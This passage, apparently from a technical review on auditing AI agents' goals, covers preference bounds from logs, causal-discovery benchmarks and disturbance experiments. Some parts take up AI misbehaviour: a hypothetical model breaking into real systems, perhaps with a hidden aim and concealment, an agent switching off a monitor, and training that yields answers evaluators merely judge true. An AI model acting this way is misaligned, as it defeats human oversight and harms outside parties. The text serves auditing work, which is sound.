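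The AI's preference for treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. This range is narrower than the −1 to 1 possible without data, but it includes zero, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI prefers.

If the decision affects neither the context nor Z, the theorem reduces to a simpler condition:

( E_a[Y | c,z] − E_b[Y | c,z] ) P(c,z) > 1 − P(z)

The left side is the observed advantage of a, weighted by how often c and z occur together. The right side is the share of cases not observed with Z = z. Without a context, the condition can hold only if Z = z in more than half of the data. Suppose 80 per cent of patients had Z = 1, and among them treatment 1 worked for 87.5 per cent and treatment 0 for 25 per cent. The left side would be 0.5 and the right side 0.2, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

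Decisions are much harder to rule out in rare contexts. Suppose Z = z in 90 per cent of cases, and an emergency occurs in 5 per cent of cases regardless of Z. The left side is at most 0.045 and the right side is 0.1, so the observer cannot rule out any decision for emergencies. This is because the theorem allows models in which fixing Z would turn every unseen case into an emergency.

Such models are often absurd. If the context is a patient's age, for example, changing blood pressure cannot affect it. When the observer can assume that the agent's model rules out such an effect, the calculation needs only cases with the same context, and an advantage of a little over 0.11 is enough. Time stamps can support this assumption by showing that the context came before Z.

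### Other changes and weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues repeat the medical calculation under several other conditions. The table lists lower bounds on the preference gap in each direction. A decision can be ruled out only if one of these bounds is above zero.

| Condition | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The second drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
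| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |
| 90 per cent of a new population have Z = 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Z fixed at 1, beliefs slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Z fixed at 1, AI pursues a close proxy for Y | −0.64 | −0.82 |

When the observer knows only that something about Z has changed, past behaviour gives no information about the agent's preferences, in the medical example or for any other data. Knowing how common each context is in the new environment helps. The bounds in the third row apply to patients with Z = 1. Bellot and colleagues note that bounds of this kind may be looser than necessary.

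In the fourth row, the AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated these bounds by sampling random distributions, which can miss the worst case. Exact arithmetic gives −0.6 and −0.9. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that notices a difference in utility only above some threshold. For such an agent, the observer can rule out a decision only if the smallest gap exceeds that threshold.

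Data from several environments can tighten the bounds and never loosen them. Suppose a change will fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 30 per cent of cases in the existing data have the values it will set. If the agent is also grounded in a trial that fixed diet at the same value, and 60 per cent of the trial's patients have the blood pressure the change will set, the unseen share falls from 70 to 40 per cent, which makes it possible to rule out a treatment.

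Knowledge of the causal graph can help more. If blood pressure and recovery had no common cause in the AI's model, outcomes for patients who already had Z = 1 would predict outcomes for everyone else at Z = 1. The AI would expect treatment 1 to always work and treatment 0 to work half the time, so it would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues consider a weaker assumption, that blood pressure and recovery are unconfounded only among patients who share the value of another recorded variable. This tightens the bounds but does not determine the answer. In both cases the graph has to describe the agent's model, and an auditor cannot check this by studying the world alone.

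### The agent's own view of fairness and harm

The same approach applies to what an agent believes about the fairness of its decisions. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the agent would expect the same utility had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose a lending agent's decisions have an average utility of 0.7 for one group. The agent could believe that this average would change by any amount from −0.7 to +0.3 if those applicants belonged to the other group.

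This range always includes zero and is always one unit wide, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them close to fair. However, Bellot and colleagues show that the data do limit the agent's beliefs under another definition of unfairness, direct discrimination, which compares groups while holding all other variables fixed.

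The paper's theorem on harm shows that behaviour puts bounds on an agent's perception of harm, so the introduction overstates the result when it says that this perception cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. On the paper's definition, a treatment harms a patient if the alternative would have worked better. From success rates of 60 and 40 per cent, an observer can conclude that the AI believes treatment 1 harms between 0 and 40 per cent of patients compared with treatment 0. In both models above, the true figure is 20 per cent, because only type C does better on treatment 0.

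### What the observer has to know

The observer in this paper has a column of utility values, which an auditor looking for a goal usually lacks. Without an assumption about how these values relate to what the agent pursues, the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

The paper's proxy example tries to relax this requirement. It assumes that when a patient is well by the recorded measure, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. The resulting bound is 0.9 P(Z = 1, Y = 1) − 1, which is never above zero, so this assumption alone cannot rule out a treatment, because the AI might still count every recorded failure as a success. The observer would also need to assume that the two measures usually agree about failures. With 90 per cent agreement on both successes and failures, the gap in the earlier example, where 80 per cent of patients are at Z = 1, is at least 0.17,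 and the observer could still rule out treatment 0.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) derives a world model from a policy and known goals, working in the opposite direction to inverse reinforcement learning. The method gives the agent many goals that can be met in either of two ways, and infers from its choices which way is more likely to succeed. If the agent performs perfectly on goals with up to 51 steps, the method can estimate a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1.

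An auditor with only a log cannot recover the missing model this way, because the method requires setting the agent's goals. It also reveals nothing about the world model of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. The method recovers how states follow one another, which usually does not show whether one variable affects another within the same state. In the medical example, those variables are blood pressure and recovery.

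The observer also needs data on every decision in every context. This requirement conflicts with the assumption that the agent maximises utility, because a medical AI that knew the success rates would always give treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the data might come from a period when the agent was still exploring. If treatment 0 never occurred, the bounds would loosen to −0.6 and −1. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) lists other reasons an action may be missing from the data, such as the agent being unable to carry it out or a rule blocking it.

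Gaps in the log of an agent's past behaviour matter most for dangerous actions. If the agent has never switched off a monitor, the log sets no upper limit on the utility the agent might expect from doing so. The auditor therefore cannot be certain that the agent would prefer any alternative, and so cannot rule the action out. Evidence from elsewhere about the action's effects would help only if the agent's beliefs matched that evidence.

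Bellot and colleagues also warn that their bounds may be unreliable in systems where feedback is important, which include most agents that act repeatedly. An auditor could treat each time step as a separate variable, but a change lasting many steps then requires a combination of values that the log rarely contains. If a variable has the required value 90 per cent of the time, independently at each step, it has that value seven times in a row only 48 per cent of the time. Without a context, that is already too rare for the auditor to rule out any decision.

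The cooling agent is the worst case. Unequal loads on the two racks would distinguish its two possible goals, but its log contains none, so P(z) is zero for that change and the bound is −1.

If the auditor asks the agent what it would do, the answer may not match the agent's later behaviour, so Bellot and colleagues leave this method out. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give answers that its evaluators would judge true.

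### What the bounds offer an auditor

If the smallest gap is above zero, the auditor has a guarantee that holds for every model consistent with the data, provided the assumptions are right. If it is below zero, the auditor can use the calculation to find which cases are missing, and so which experiment would help most.

An auditor can also use the theorem to test a suspected goal. The auditor computes the suspected utility from the log, works out which decisions that goal rules out under some new condition, and waits for the condition to occur. In the example with 80 per cent of patients at Z = 1, an AI that maximised recovery would never give treatment 0 to patients on the second drug. If the AI did so, it was not maximising recovery, its beliefs about the treatments were wrong, or it was choosing badly. The auditor would need other evidence to tell these explanations apart. If the AI gave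 treatment 1, as predicted, the result would be consistent with the suspected goal, but also with any other goal that favours treatment 1.

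## Results on recordings: rivers, a microprocessor, drivers and software agents

Researchers can check a causal-discovery algorithm only where they already know the right graph, so most tests use rivers, simulations or machines instead of AI agents. These tests help an auditor decide how far to trust the arrows in a graph, but they provide almost no evidence about goals. In the studies of drivers and software agents, the researchers mostly supplied the goal, and none of these studies recovered an unknown goal from a log.

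### Rivers

Water that passes one gauge on a river later passes the next gauge downstream, so a map of a river system is also a causal graph. In *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) used such maps to build a large test for time-series causal discovery. Their data cover 666 gauging stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria, with a flow reading every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023. They worked out the graphs' true arrows from station records, remote sensing and Wikipedia, then checked each one by hand.

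Running the algorithms on hundreds of stations at once is not feasible, so the researchers ran them on small groups of stations. The largest set has more than 7,500 groups. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a true arrow above a false one. A perfect method scores 1, and a method that reports no arrows scores 0.5.

They also scored some very simple rules. One draws an arrow from each station to every station with a higher average flow, because rivers usually get bigger downstream. On three stations along a growing river, this rule finds both true arrows but adds a false one from the first station to the third, so it scores 0.875. A stricter rule draws an arrow from each station only to the one with the next-highest average flow.

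| Method | Five connected stations | Three stations in a chain | Five stations with a hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger test | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| CDMI, a Granger method with neural networks | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| VARLiNGAM | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Rule: arrow to every larger station | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
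| Rule: arrow to the next larger station | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The linear Granger test, the oldest and simplest of the algorithms, was the most reliable. The first rule ignores the order of events, yet it did as well as VARLiNGAM and better than PCMCI and DYNOTEARS on groups of five connected stations. The stricter rule beat every algorithm on chains of three stations.

Stein and colleagues think two features of rivers make the task hard. Water flows faster when a river is high, so the delay between cause and effect varies, but many methods assume it is fixed. Rain also falls on many stations at once and acts as a hidden common cause. Agent logs can have both problems, for example when a busy server slows some tool calls and makes others fail.

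The scores also depended on the period analysed. In a region with 42 stations, DYNOTEARS scored 0.79 on the full five years, 0.80 on four weeks that included a flood, and 0.60 on a month with almost no rain. PCMCI did best in the dry month, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.60 in each of the other two periods. An auditor with a long log would also have to choose a period, but without a true graph to show which one suits the method. The published scores are also optimistic, because Stein and colleagues report each method with its best settings, and finding those settings requires the true graph.

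The most encouraging result came from a neural network that learns to draw graphs from examples. Extra training on Bavarian rivers improved its results on every set of eastern German rivers, and it beat the best other method on half of them. An auditor could similarly give the network extra training on logs from agents whose workings are already known, although two AI agents probably have less in common than two German river systems.

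Background knowledge of river size was about as useful as a sophisticated algorithm. An auditor who knows what each of an agent's tools does has similar knowledge, and should check that an algorithm produces a better graph than one based on that knowledge alone.

### Simulations with one difficulty at a time

Simulated data let researchers change one property and hold the rest fixed. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) tested eight algorithms on nine graphs with four, six or eight variables and 1,000 rows of data per run. In the table, the first number is the percentage of true arrows that the method found, and the second is the percentage of its reported arrows that were false.

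| Method | Linear effects | Nonlinear effects | Effects that drift over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 100 / 1 | 99 / 1 | 98 / 1 |
| CUTS+, a neural-network method | 87 / 36 | 94 / 27 | 81 / 33 |
| VARLiNGAM | 80 / 27 | 79 / 25 | 81 / 27 |
| PCMCI with a nonlinear test (four variables only) | 67 / 5 | 67 / 7 | 67 / 6 |
| PCMCI with a linear test | 65 / 12 | 65 / 8 | 65 / 12 |
| Pairwise Granger test | 65 / 67 | 65 / 67 | 65 / 67 |
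| CD-NOD | 3 / 92 | 2 / 94 | 3 / 92 |

The eighth algorithm is a version of VARLiNGAM that fills gaps in the data with averages, and it scores almost the same as the original on complete data. CD-NOD detects only effects within a time step, so it misses the lagged arrows. As with the rivers, the scores are biased upward because Ferdous and Gani tuned the methods using the true graph, though on a separate run.

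The Granger test did best on the rivers but nearly the worst here because the two studies used different versions. The version here compares two series at a time, so it also reports indirect effects. VARLiNGAM was also at a disadvantage because it relies on non-Gaussian noise, and the simulated noise is Gaussian.

DYNOTEARS owes part of its near-perfect score to a pattern in the simulated data. Each variable adds noise of the same size to whatever it inherits from its causes, so variance tends to grow along the causal arrows. Ferdous and Gani built a crude control method that sorts the variables by variance and then runs regressions. It had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are true.

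They then rescaled every variable to the same variance, which leaves the true graph unchanged. DYNOTEARS's score fell to 0.82 and the control's to 0.81. A second control, which put the variables in random order, scored 0.79 both before and after rescaling. It still used the time order of the values, so regression with time stamps gave nearly as good a graph as DYNOTEARS.

Using variance is legitimate if the noise is equally large in every column, but an auditor has little reason to expect that in a log that records seconds, bytes and failed tests. The problem was worse on data with a seasonal cycle, where DYNOTEARS scored 0.79 on the original scale and 0.46 after rescaling. An agent whose work follows office hours would produce similar cycles.

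The nonlinear effects in the table were also fairly mild, because a larger input always gave a larger output. When Ferdous and Gani used sine waves instead, DYNOTEARS dropped from 0.99 to 0.88. They also tried equations that combine sines, cosines, squares and cubes with a seasonal cycle, taken from the earlier *TimeGraph* (Ferdous, Hossain and Gani, 2025). DYNOTEARS scored 0.21 on these equations even after tuning, and the other standard methods they tried scored about 0.1 at their default settings.

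Squares are hard for linear methods because large positive and large negative values of the cause have the same effect, so the linear relationship can be zero. An agent that sends an alert whenever a temperature is too high or too low would produce this pattern. A linear test could then find no arrow from the temperature to the alerts, even though the agent responds only to the temperature.

Gradual drift made little difference to any method, which is reassuring for audits of agents that change slowly. The drifting data contained no sudden switches like an agent's move from planning to execution.

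Missing data were a bigger obstacle. Six of the eight algorithms cannot run on a table with gaps. CUTS+ can, and its F1 was 0.75 when a random fifth of the values was missing. Its F1 fell to 0.62 when the largest fifth of each variable's values was missing instead. The version of VARLiNGAM that fills gaps scored 0.61 and 0.50, respectively. An agent log could easily have the second kind of gap, for instance if the logging software drops outputs above a certain length.

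All of these simulations record every common cause. Ferdous and colleagues tested the effect of leaving one out, on datasets with four variables and 500 rows. With linear effects, Gaussian noise and no hidden cause, PCMCI+ found all nine true arrows and no false ones. With a hidden cause, it found six true arrows and six false ones. LPCMCI, which allows for hidden causes, found all nine true arrows and three false ones.

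This is the result one would hope for from LPCMCI, but the evidence is limited. LPCMCI found only seven of the nine arrows when there was no hidden cause, which suggests that chance affected the scores, and Ferdous and colleagues present the comparison as a demonstration of their datasets. On the seasonal equations with a hidden cause, LPCMCI found only one of the nine arrows, and 93 per cent of the arrows it reported were false. It found none without the hidden cause, so the shape of the effects was probably the main obstacle.

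### A microprocessor and a crab's stomach

A test on a system with a known purpose can also show whether a correct arrow helps explain what the system is doing. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They recorded the chip as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

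For the Granger analysis, they averaged the switching activity in each of five regions of the chip. Two regions belong to the decoder, which turns each instruction into control signals. The other three contain the registers, which hold numbers; the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic; and the status bits, which record facts about the latest result. The test for each pair of regions accounted for the activity of the remaining regions.

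The analysis correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong it also found a link between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. These two errors are the only differences between the games' graphs that Jonas and Kording describe, and they don't show how the games themselves differ.

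The correct arrows contain no information about the games either, because they describe how parts of the chip exchange signals, and this is much the same whatever program is running. Jonas and Kording had recordings from inside the chip, which the auditor of a black-box agent lacks, but they still concluded that the analysis gave limited insight into how the chip works.

Looking for parts that track an outcome was also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five examples in the paper have no direct role in setting that brightness. Similarly, an agent's messages might follow a company's share price because both respond to the news, even if the agent has no interest in the price.

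Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 186 transistors stopped exactly one of the three games from starting. These transistors perform basic operations, such as addition, that are useful to many programs, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Disabling a part can show that a task needs it without showing what the part is for.

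The recordings covered only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording suggest that experiments that isolate one operation at a time would be easier to interpret.

Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011) ran a similar check on living tissue in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*. They used a small circuit from the crab's stomach whose connections biologists had already mapped. Three groups of neurons, PD, LP and PY, fire in turn, repeatedly. In recordings from four crabs, the analysis found the real connections from PD to LP and from LP to PY. In all four, it also reported a connection from PY to PD that does not exist.

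The researchers attribute the false link to the regular rhythm. PD always fires a predictable time after PY, so PY's activity helps to forecast PD even though PD generates its own rhythm. When they simulated three neurons with the same connections but irregular firing, the false link disappeared. In 84 more realistic simulations, the false link was stronger in networks with a regular rhythm, with an average Granger value of 0.22 compared with 0.15 in the others.

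Software agents often work in cycles. If an agent checks a mailbox, updates a spreadsheet and makes a backup every hour, each backup helps predict the next mailbox check. A Granger test could wrongly identify backups as a cause of mailbox checks, even though a clock triggers both.

The 84 simulations also showed no relationship between the strength of a connection and its Granger value. Kispersky and colleagues suggest that the properties of the receiving neuron can make up for a weak connection or dampen a strong one. This is another reason not to rank an agent's possible targets by the strength of the arrows leading to them.

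Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, argue that the mechanisms that keep a circuit working when parts of it fail also cause Granger analysis to fail. If many different sets of connections can produce the same rhythm, we cannot infer from the rhythm which connections are present. This is plausible, and would also apply to an agent that has several ways to reach the same result. But Kispersky and colleagues did not test it by damaging a circuit, and their comparisons support the narrower explanation that regular rhythms create false arrows.

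A form of transfer entropy designed for events at irregular times may avoid the problem. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* (2021) reports that it gives correct results on a simulated version of the crab circuit. Tool calls also occur at irregular times, so this method may suit agent logs better than methods that need data at regular intervals.

### Drivers on a motorway

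Drivers are more like AI agents than rivers or microchips are, because they choose actions for reasons. In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) used recordings of German motorways to try to find out which drivers influence which others. They selected 3,396 scenes, each with two cars in convoy and a third car in another lane. They assumed the true causal graph was a single arrow from the lead car to the car behind it. This is reasonable, but they had no independent record of what influenced each driver.

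The first step turns each car's movements into a list of decisions. A possible decision starts when the car speeds up or slows down by at least 0.2 metres per second squared, and ends when the change drops below that rate. Howard and Kunze keep it if it lasts at least a second and changes the speed by at least 1 metre per second. They treat the final speed as the driver's target. Slowing from 30 to 26 metres per second over four seconds, for example, counts as a decision to travel at 26.

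This step already assumes that the speed a driver settles at is the speed they wanted. A driver who meant to slow to 20 but changed their mind at 26 would appear to have wanted 26. Howard and Kunze list a separate check of the extracted decisions as future work.

The second step replaces correlations with simulated counterfactuals, which are estimates of what would have happened if a driver had decided differently. For each pair of decisions by different drivers, the simulator replays the scene with both decisions, without the first, without the second, and without either. Suppose the lead car brakes and the car behind then brakes too. The method draws an arrow if the replays come out like this:

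| Lead car brakes | Car behind brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No collision |
| Yes | No | Collision |
| No | No | No collision |

The second driver had to brake because the first one did. The method also draws an arrow if the first decision made the second one safe, as when the lead car speeds up and the car behind follows. It draws no arrow if the cars would have collided had neither driver acted, since the second driver might have had to act anyway.

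This collision test reached an F1 of 0.649. DYNOTEARS, the best of the standard methods, scored about 0.2 lower. Choosing each of the six possible arrows by coin flip would give an F1 of about 0.25. The simulations took an average of 3.2 seconds per scene, compared with 0.4 seconds for DYNOTEARS.

Howard and Kunze also tried a more detailed model of what drivers want, using a reward function that combined the time to a possible collision, actual collisions and speed. This version scored only 0.514. A combination of the two tests scored 0.643, and did best at the strictest reward threshold, where the reward influenced the result least. Howard and Kunze still see promise in the reward version but say it needs more tuning.

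The collision test used the laws of motion and the assumption that drivers avoid crashes, neither of which was available to DYNOTEARS. It finds causal links by assuming a goal, which an auditor would instead want to infer from the links. An auditor could try running the test with several candidate goals and checking which one best recovers links that are already known. The comparison between the two versions is a small example of this, but the reward version's lower score could be due to poor tuning as easily as to a wrong assumption about what drivers want. Many goals would also give identical results. For example, a driver who fears injury and one who fears a repair bill would brake at the same moment.

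Howard (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, later extended the method to estimate each agent's reward parameters. This is the only work discussed here that infers anything about what an agent wants, and it fixes the form of the reward in advance. The extended method can represent more kinds of behaviour, but Howard reports that it performed about as well as the original, so estimating the drivers' motives did not clearly improve the causal graph.

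### A hacking agent's strategies

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, used the logs of HackingBuddyGPT, an AI agent that uses a language model to test computer security. With DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, the agent tried to gain full control of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. It had 20 attempts at each machine and up to 20 turns per attempt.

Raw logs of commands and outputs are too varied to compare directly, so a language model first sorts them into categories. A command might fall under "check permissions" and its output under "found an exploitable permission". The model then merges categories that mean the same thing and labels every step of every attempt.

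Next, an algorithm called Alergia arranges each machine's 20 labelled sequences in a tree and merges points from which the attempts continue in similar ways. The result is a state machine, a diagram of situations with the probability of moving from each one to the next. Because Alergia compares what happens afterwards, it can separate two situations that look the same in the log but lead to different behaviour. The diagram can therefore reflect some of the agent's hidden memory.

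One of the machines let an ordinary user run any command with full privileges and no password. After discovering this, the agent took control immediately in 30 per cent of cases. In the others, it first ran further commands, such as one that only displays the current user's identity. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they do not know exactly why it ran this command when it already had enough information to take control. It may have been checking that the privileges worked or repeating a sequence common in its training data, and the same state machine fits both explanations.

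The diagrams contain useful information about how to do the task. The researchers turned them into hints for a much smaller model, which had succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts without help. It succeeded in 17 with the best of four kinds of hint, but in only 1 with the worst. This shows that some recovered strategies work, but it doesn't show why the original agent followed them.

The state machines are also not causal graphs. On the machine described above, the agent had a 0.4 probability of gaining control within two steps of listing its privileges. This figure does not show whether the agent needed the list, because the agent might have tried the same attack without it. To find out, someone would have to change the command's output and watch what the agent does next.

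This analysis took the agent's goal as given. The agent's task was to break into the machines, and the researchers marked the last step of each attempt as a success or a failure. Even a category such as "exploitable permission" makes sense only to someone who already knows that the agent is attacking. Without this information, an auditor could still look for the state in which most attempts end, which would be a good clue to the goal unless they end there only because the harness stops the agent.

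### What the record of a break-in can settle

Suppose a company tests whether an AI model can break into computer systems. The model's instructions describe its environment as a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet, and it breaks into real outside systems. An auditor then reads the action log to find out what the model was trying to do.

An auditor with a complete action log could see which systems the model reached, which commands it used, and what it had seen beforehand. The auditor could then confirm that the model's actions caused the break-in and check whether the model had received signs that the systems were real. Deleted records or disguised files would be evidence of concealment.

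The log would tell us less about the model's aims. The model may have believed it was in a simulation and carried out the task. It may have suspected that the systems were real and put the task first. Or it may have wanted access to outside systems for some other purpose and used the task as an opportunity to get it. All three aims could lead to the same commands up to the break-in, and the causal graph of those commands would then be the same.

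The explanations imply different later behaviour. Stopping as soon as the model saw unmistakable evidence that a system was real would favour the first explanation, while continuing to explore after finishing the task would favour the third. An auditor should look for such moments in the log, but they may not occur, and a model can also miss evidence or continue out of habit.

An auditor who called the model reckless would partly be judging its beliefs, because recklessness implies some awareness that the systems might be real. A lack of concealment would be only weak evidence against a hidden aim, because a model with such an aim would have had no reason to hide if it thought nobody was watching, just as a model that thought it was in a simulation would have had none.

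## Experiments that change the agent's surroundings

An auditor who can change an agent's surroundings can create situations missing from the agent's log. If two features have always occurred together, the auditor can separate them and see which one the agent follows. If a variable has always been steady, the auditor can disturb it and see whether the agent corrects the change. These experiments can reveal things no recording can, but only about the variables the auditor thinks to change.

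### Moving the pill and opening the door

Déletang and colleagues gave the clearest early demonstration, using small agents in simulated mazes. In the maze described earlier, the reward pill's side always matched the floor type, and both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then randomly chose in each run whether to move the pill to the other arm, without changing the floor. When the pill ended up on the left, one agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536, close to the 0.5 we would expect if it ignored the pill.

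Changing the floor instead gave the opposite result. The floor type determined the second agent's choice in about 99 per cent of runs and made almost no difference to the first agent's. The second agent had trained only in mazes where the pill and the floor matched, while the first had trained on all four combinations.

Another experiment tested whether agents collect a key because they need it. The reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed and that only the key could open. With the door closed, both agents picked up the key with a probability of 0.998. With the door open, one agent picked it up about half the time (0.513) and the other almost always (0.996). This suggests that the first agent collected the key at least partly to get through the door. The second had trained only with closed doors and may have fetched the key out of habit, but an agent that valued keys for their own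 sake would have behaved the same way.

Observation alone also may not show which of two agents is responding to the other. Déletang and colleagues put a blue and a red agent in a corridor, where both step left or right at the same moment. One leads by moving at random, and the other copies it, apart from occasional random moves. From recordings alone, the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5, because a blue leader with a red imitator produces the same pairs of moves as the reverse.

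The researchers then forced red to step left. If blue leads, it ignores red and steps left half the time. If blue imitates, it should nearly always step left too. When blue stepped left, the probability that blue leads fell to 0.361. When blue stepped right, it rose to 0.823. These figures fit an imitator that matches the leader about 89 per cent of the time:

P(blue leads, if blue steps left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.89) ≈ 0.36
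P(blue leads, if blue steps right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.11) ≈ 0.82

One forced move is weak evidence, but evidence accumulates over repeated moves. Nine matches in a row would bring the probability that blue leads below 1 per cent.

In all these experiments, the analyst chose the variables and the competing explanations. The maze contained little besides the floor, so the floor was easy to suspect, and the corridor had only two possible leaders. Déletang and colleagues call finding the right hypotheses and experiments the main challenge of their method, and say it is unclear how to automate that search. They also had a simulator that could rewind a run, change one thing and continue, which an auditor of a deployed agent may not have.

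### The test for the controlled variable

A target variable needs a different kind of experiment, because a successful agent keeps it steady and there is little variation to observe. Marken (2008), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, traces the idea to the psychologist William James, who compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card that blocks their path, whereas Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet. Without an obstacle, both move towards what attracts them, so we need the obstacle to see the difference.

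Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, developed a mathematical version. The quantity that a system senses is the sum of the system's own effect on it and the effect of outside disturbances. In the notation used earlier for Kennaway's controller, a simple version that Marken gives is

P = O + D
O = G (R − P)

The gain, G, sets how strongly the output responds to an error. Solving the two equations gives

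P = G R / (1 + G) + D / (1 + G)

Without the agent, a disturbance of 100 would move P by 100. With a gain of 99, it moves P by 1. The test for the controlled variable looks for this gap between the expected and the actual change:

1. Propose a variable that the agent may be controlling.
2. Predict how a particular disturbance would change that variable if the agent did not control it.
3. Apply the disturbance.
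4. Compare the actual change with the prediction.

If the variable changes as predicted for a variable the agent isn't controlling, the auditor drops it and proposes another. If it changes much less, the agent may be controlling it, and the auditor tries other disturbances. Marken continues until the hypothesis of control correctly predicts the effects of several different disturbances.

*Looking At Behavior through Control Theory Glasses* points out that this experiment, unlike most, looks for a missing effect. The essay describes an online demonstration in which three cars appear to follow a red car around a screen. Only one is following it, and the other two take the same path by coincidence. Nobody can tell them apart by watching. When the viewer moves the red car off its path, the car that is following stays behind it and the other two carry on as before.

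A disturbance can also have no effect on a variable that no agent is controlling. A room with thick walls, for example, may stay cool without any agent, so an auditor should check that the disturbance moves the variable when the agent is off.

It is important to try several disturbances because a wrong hypothesis can pass one test. Marken describes a study of baseball fielders, who seemed to run so that the ball's path looked straight to them. The path did look straight for ordinary fly balls, but not when researchers repeated the test with dogs chasing frisbees. Marken argues that the researchers should have rejected the hypothesis, and proposes that the catcher instead controls the ball's apparent vertical speed and its sideways displacement. A model based on these two variables reproduced both sets of results.

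An auditor can also apply the same disturbance twice. In one of Marken's experiments, a person used a mouse to keep a cursor on a target while a computer disturbed the cursor. The correlation between cursor and mouse movements was only 0.03, near zero as in Kennaway's simulation. But when the computer repeated the disturbance, the mouse movements in the two periods had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for the cursor movements. The person was therefore responding consistently to something that was barely detectable from the cursor's position.

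Disturbances can be social as well as physical. *Looking At Behavior through Control Theory Glasses* suggests walking into someone's personal space to see if they back away, or making a mildly disrespectful remark to see if they defend their self-respect. For an agent that reads text, the disturbance can be a message. An auditor who suspects that a scheduling agent keeps its manager's afternoons free could test this by requesting a meeting at three o'clock.

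### Heating one rack

The cooling agent's log already contains a disturbance, the heat load. With noise of variance 1, the temperature has a variance of 1 when the agent's control is at full strength (k = 1), and would have a variance of 5.26 without control. This gap is good evidence that the agent controls the temperature.

To make this comparison, the auditor must know how the room would behave without the agent. The auditor can calculate this by adding the previous command back to the temperature, because T(t) + A(t−1) = D(t), but only if they know that a unit of cooling lowers the temperature by one unit. A regression on the full-strength agent's log would estimate the effect of cooling as zero. The auditor would then predict a variance of 1 without the agent and wrongly conclude that the agent controls nothing. They could avoid this mistake by using knowledge of the equipment or by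 briefly switching the agent off.

Even a correct calculation can't show which temperature the agent controls. Rack 1, rack 2 and their average are always equal in the log, so each passes the test with the same ratio of 5.26. To separate them, the auditor puts a heater on rack 2 that raises its temperature by a constant h:

T1(t) = D(t) − A(t−1)
T2(t) = D(t) + h − A(t−1)

The agent as first described reads only the load, so it would not react to the heater. Suppose instead that it detects the change and fully adjusts its cooling. An agent that holds rack 1's temperature steady has nothing to correct and leaves the racks at 0 and h on average. One that holds the average temperature of the racks steady adds h/2 of cooling, which leaves them at −h/2 and +h/2.

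The table adds two other agents and a second experiment, in which the heater is on rack 1. Each cell gives the average temperatures of rack 1 and rack 2, in that order.

| Agent | Heater on rack 2 | Heater on rack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds rack 1 | 0 and h | 0 and −h |
| Holds the average | −h/2 and +h/2 | +h/2 and −h/2 |
| Holds rack 2 | −h and 0 | h and 0 |
| Follows its old rule and ignores the heater | 0 and h | h and 0 |

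Heating rack 2 cannot distinguish an agent that holds rack 1's temperature steady from one that ignores the heater, because a heater on rack 2 would not change rack 1's temperature even without an agent. An auditor who stopped there might conclude that the agent protects rack 1, when it may simply have failed to adjust. To avoid this error, the auditor has to heat rack 1 as well, which is the second step of the test.

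The experiment can also measure goals that lie between these. If the agent holds a weighted average of the two temperatures steady, with weight w on rack 1 and 1 − w on rack 2, a heater on rack 2 leads it to add (1 − w)h of cooling. Rack 2 then settles at wh, so dividing its temperature by h gives w. A reading of three quarters of h would mean the agent weights rack 1 three times as heavily as rack 2.

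Some goals still give identical results. An agent might minimise T1² + T2² to keep each rack close to the desired level. If the auditor heats the racks by h1 and h2, this agent and the one that holds the average both add (h1 + h2)/2 of cooling, so no choice of h1 and h2 can tell them apart. The auditor would instead have to change what the agent's actions can do, for example by adding a fan that moves heat from one rack to the other.

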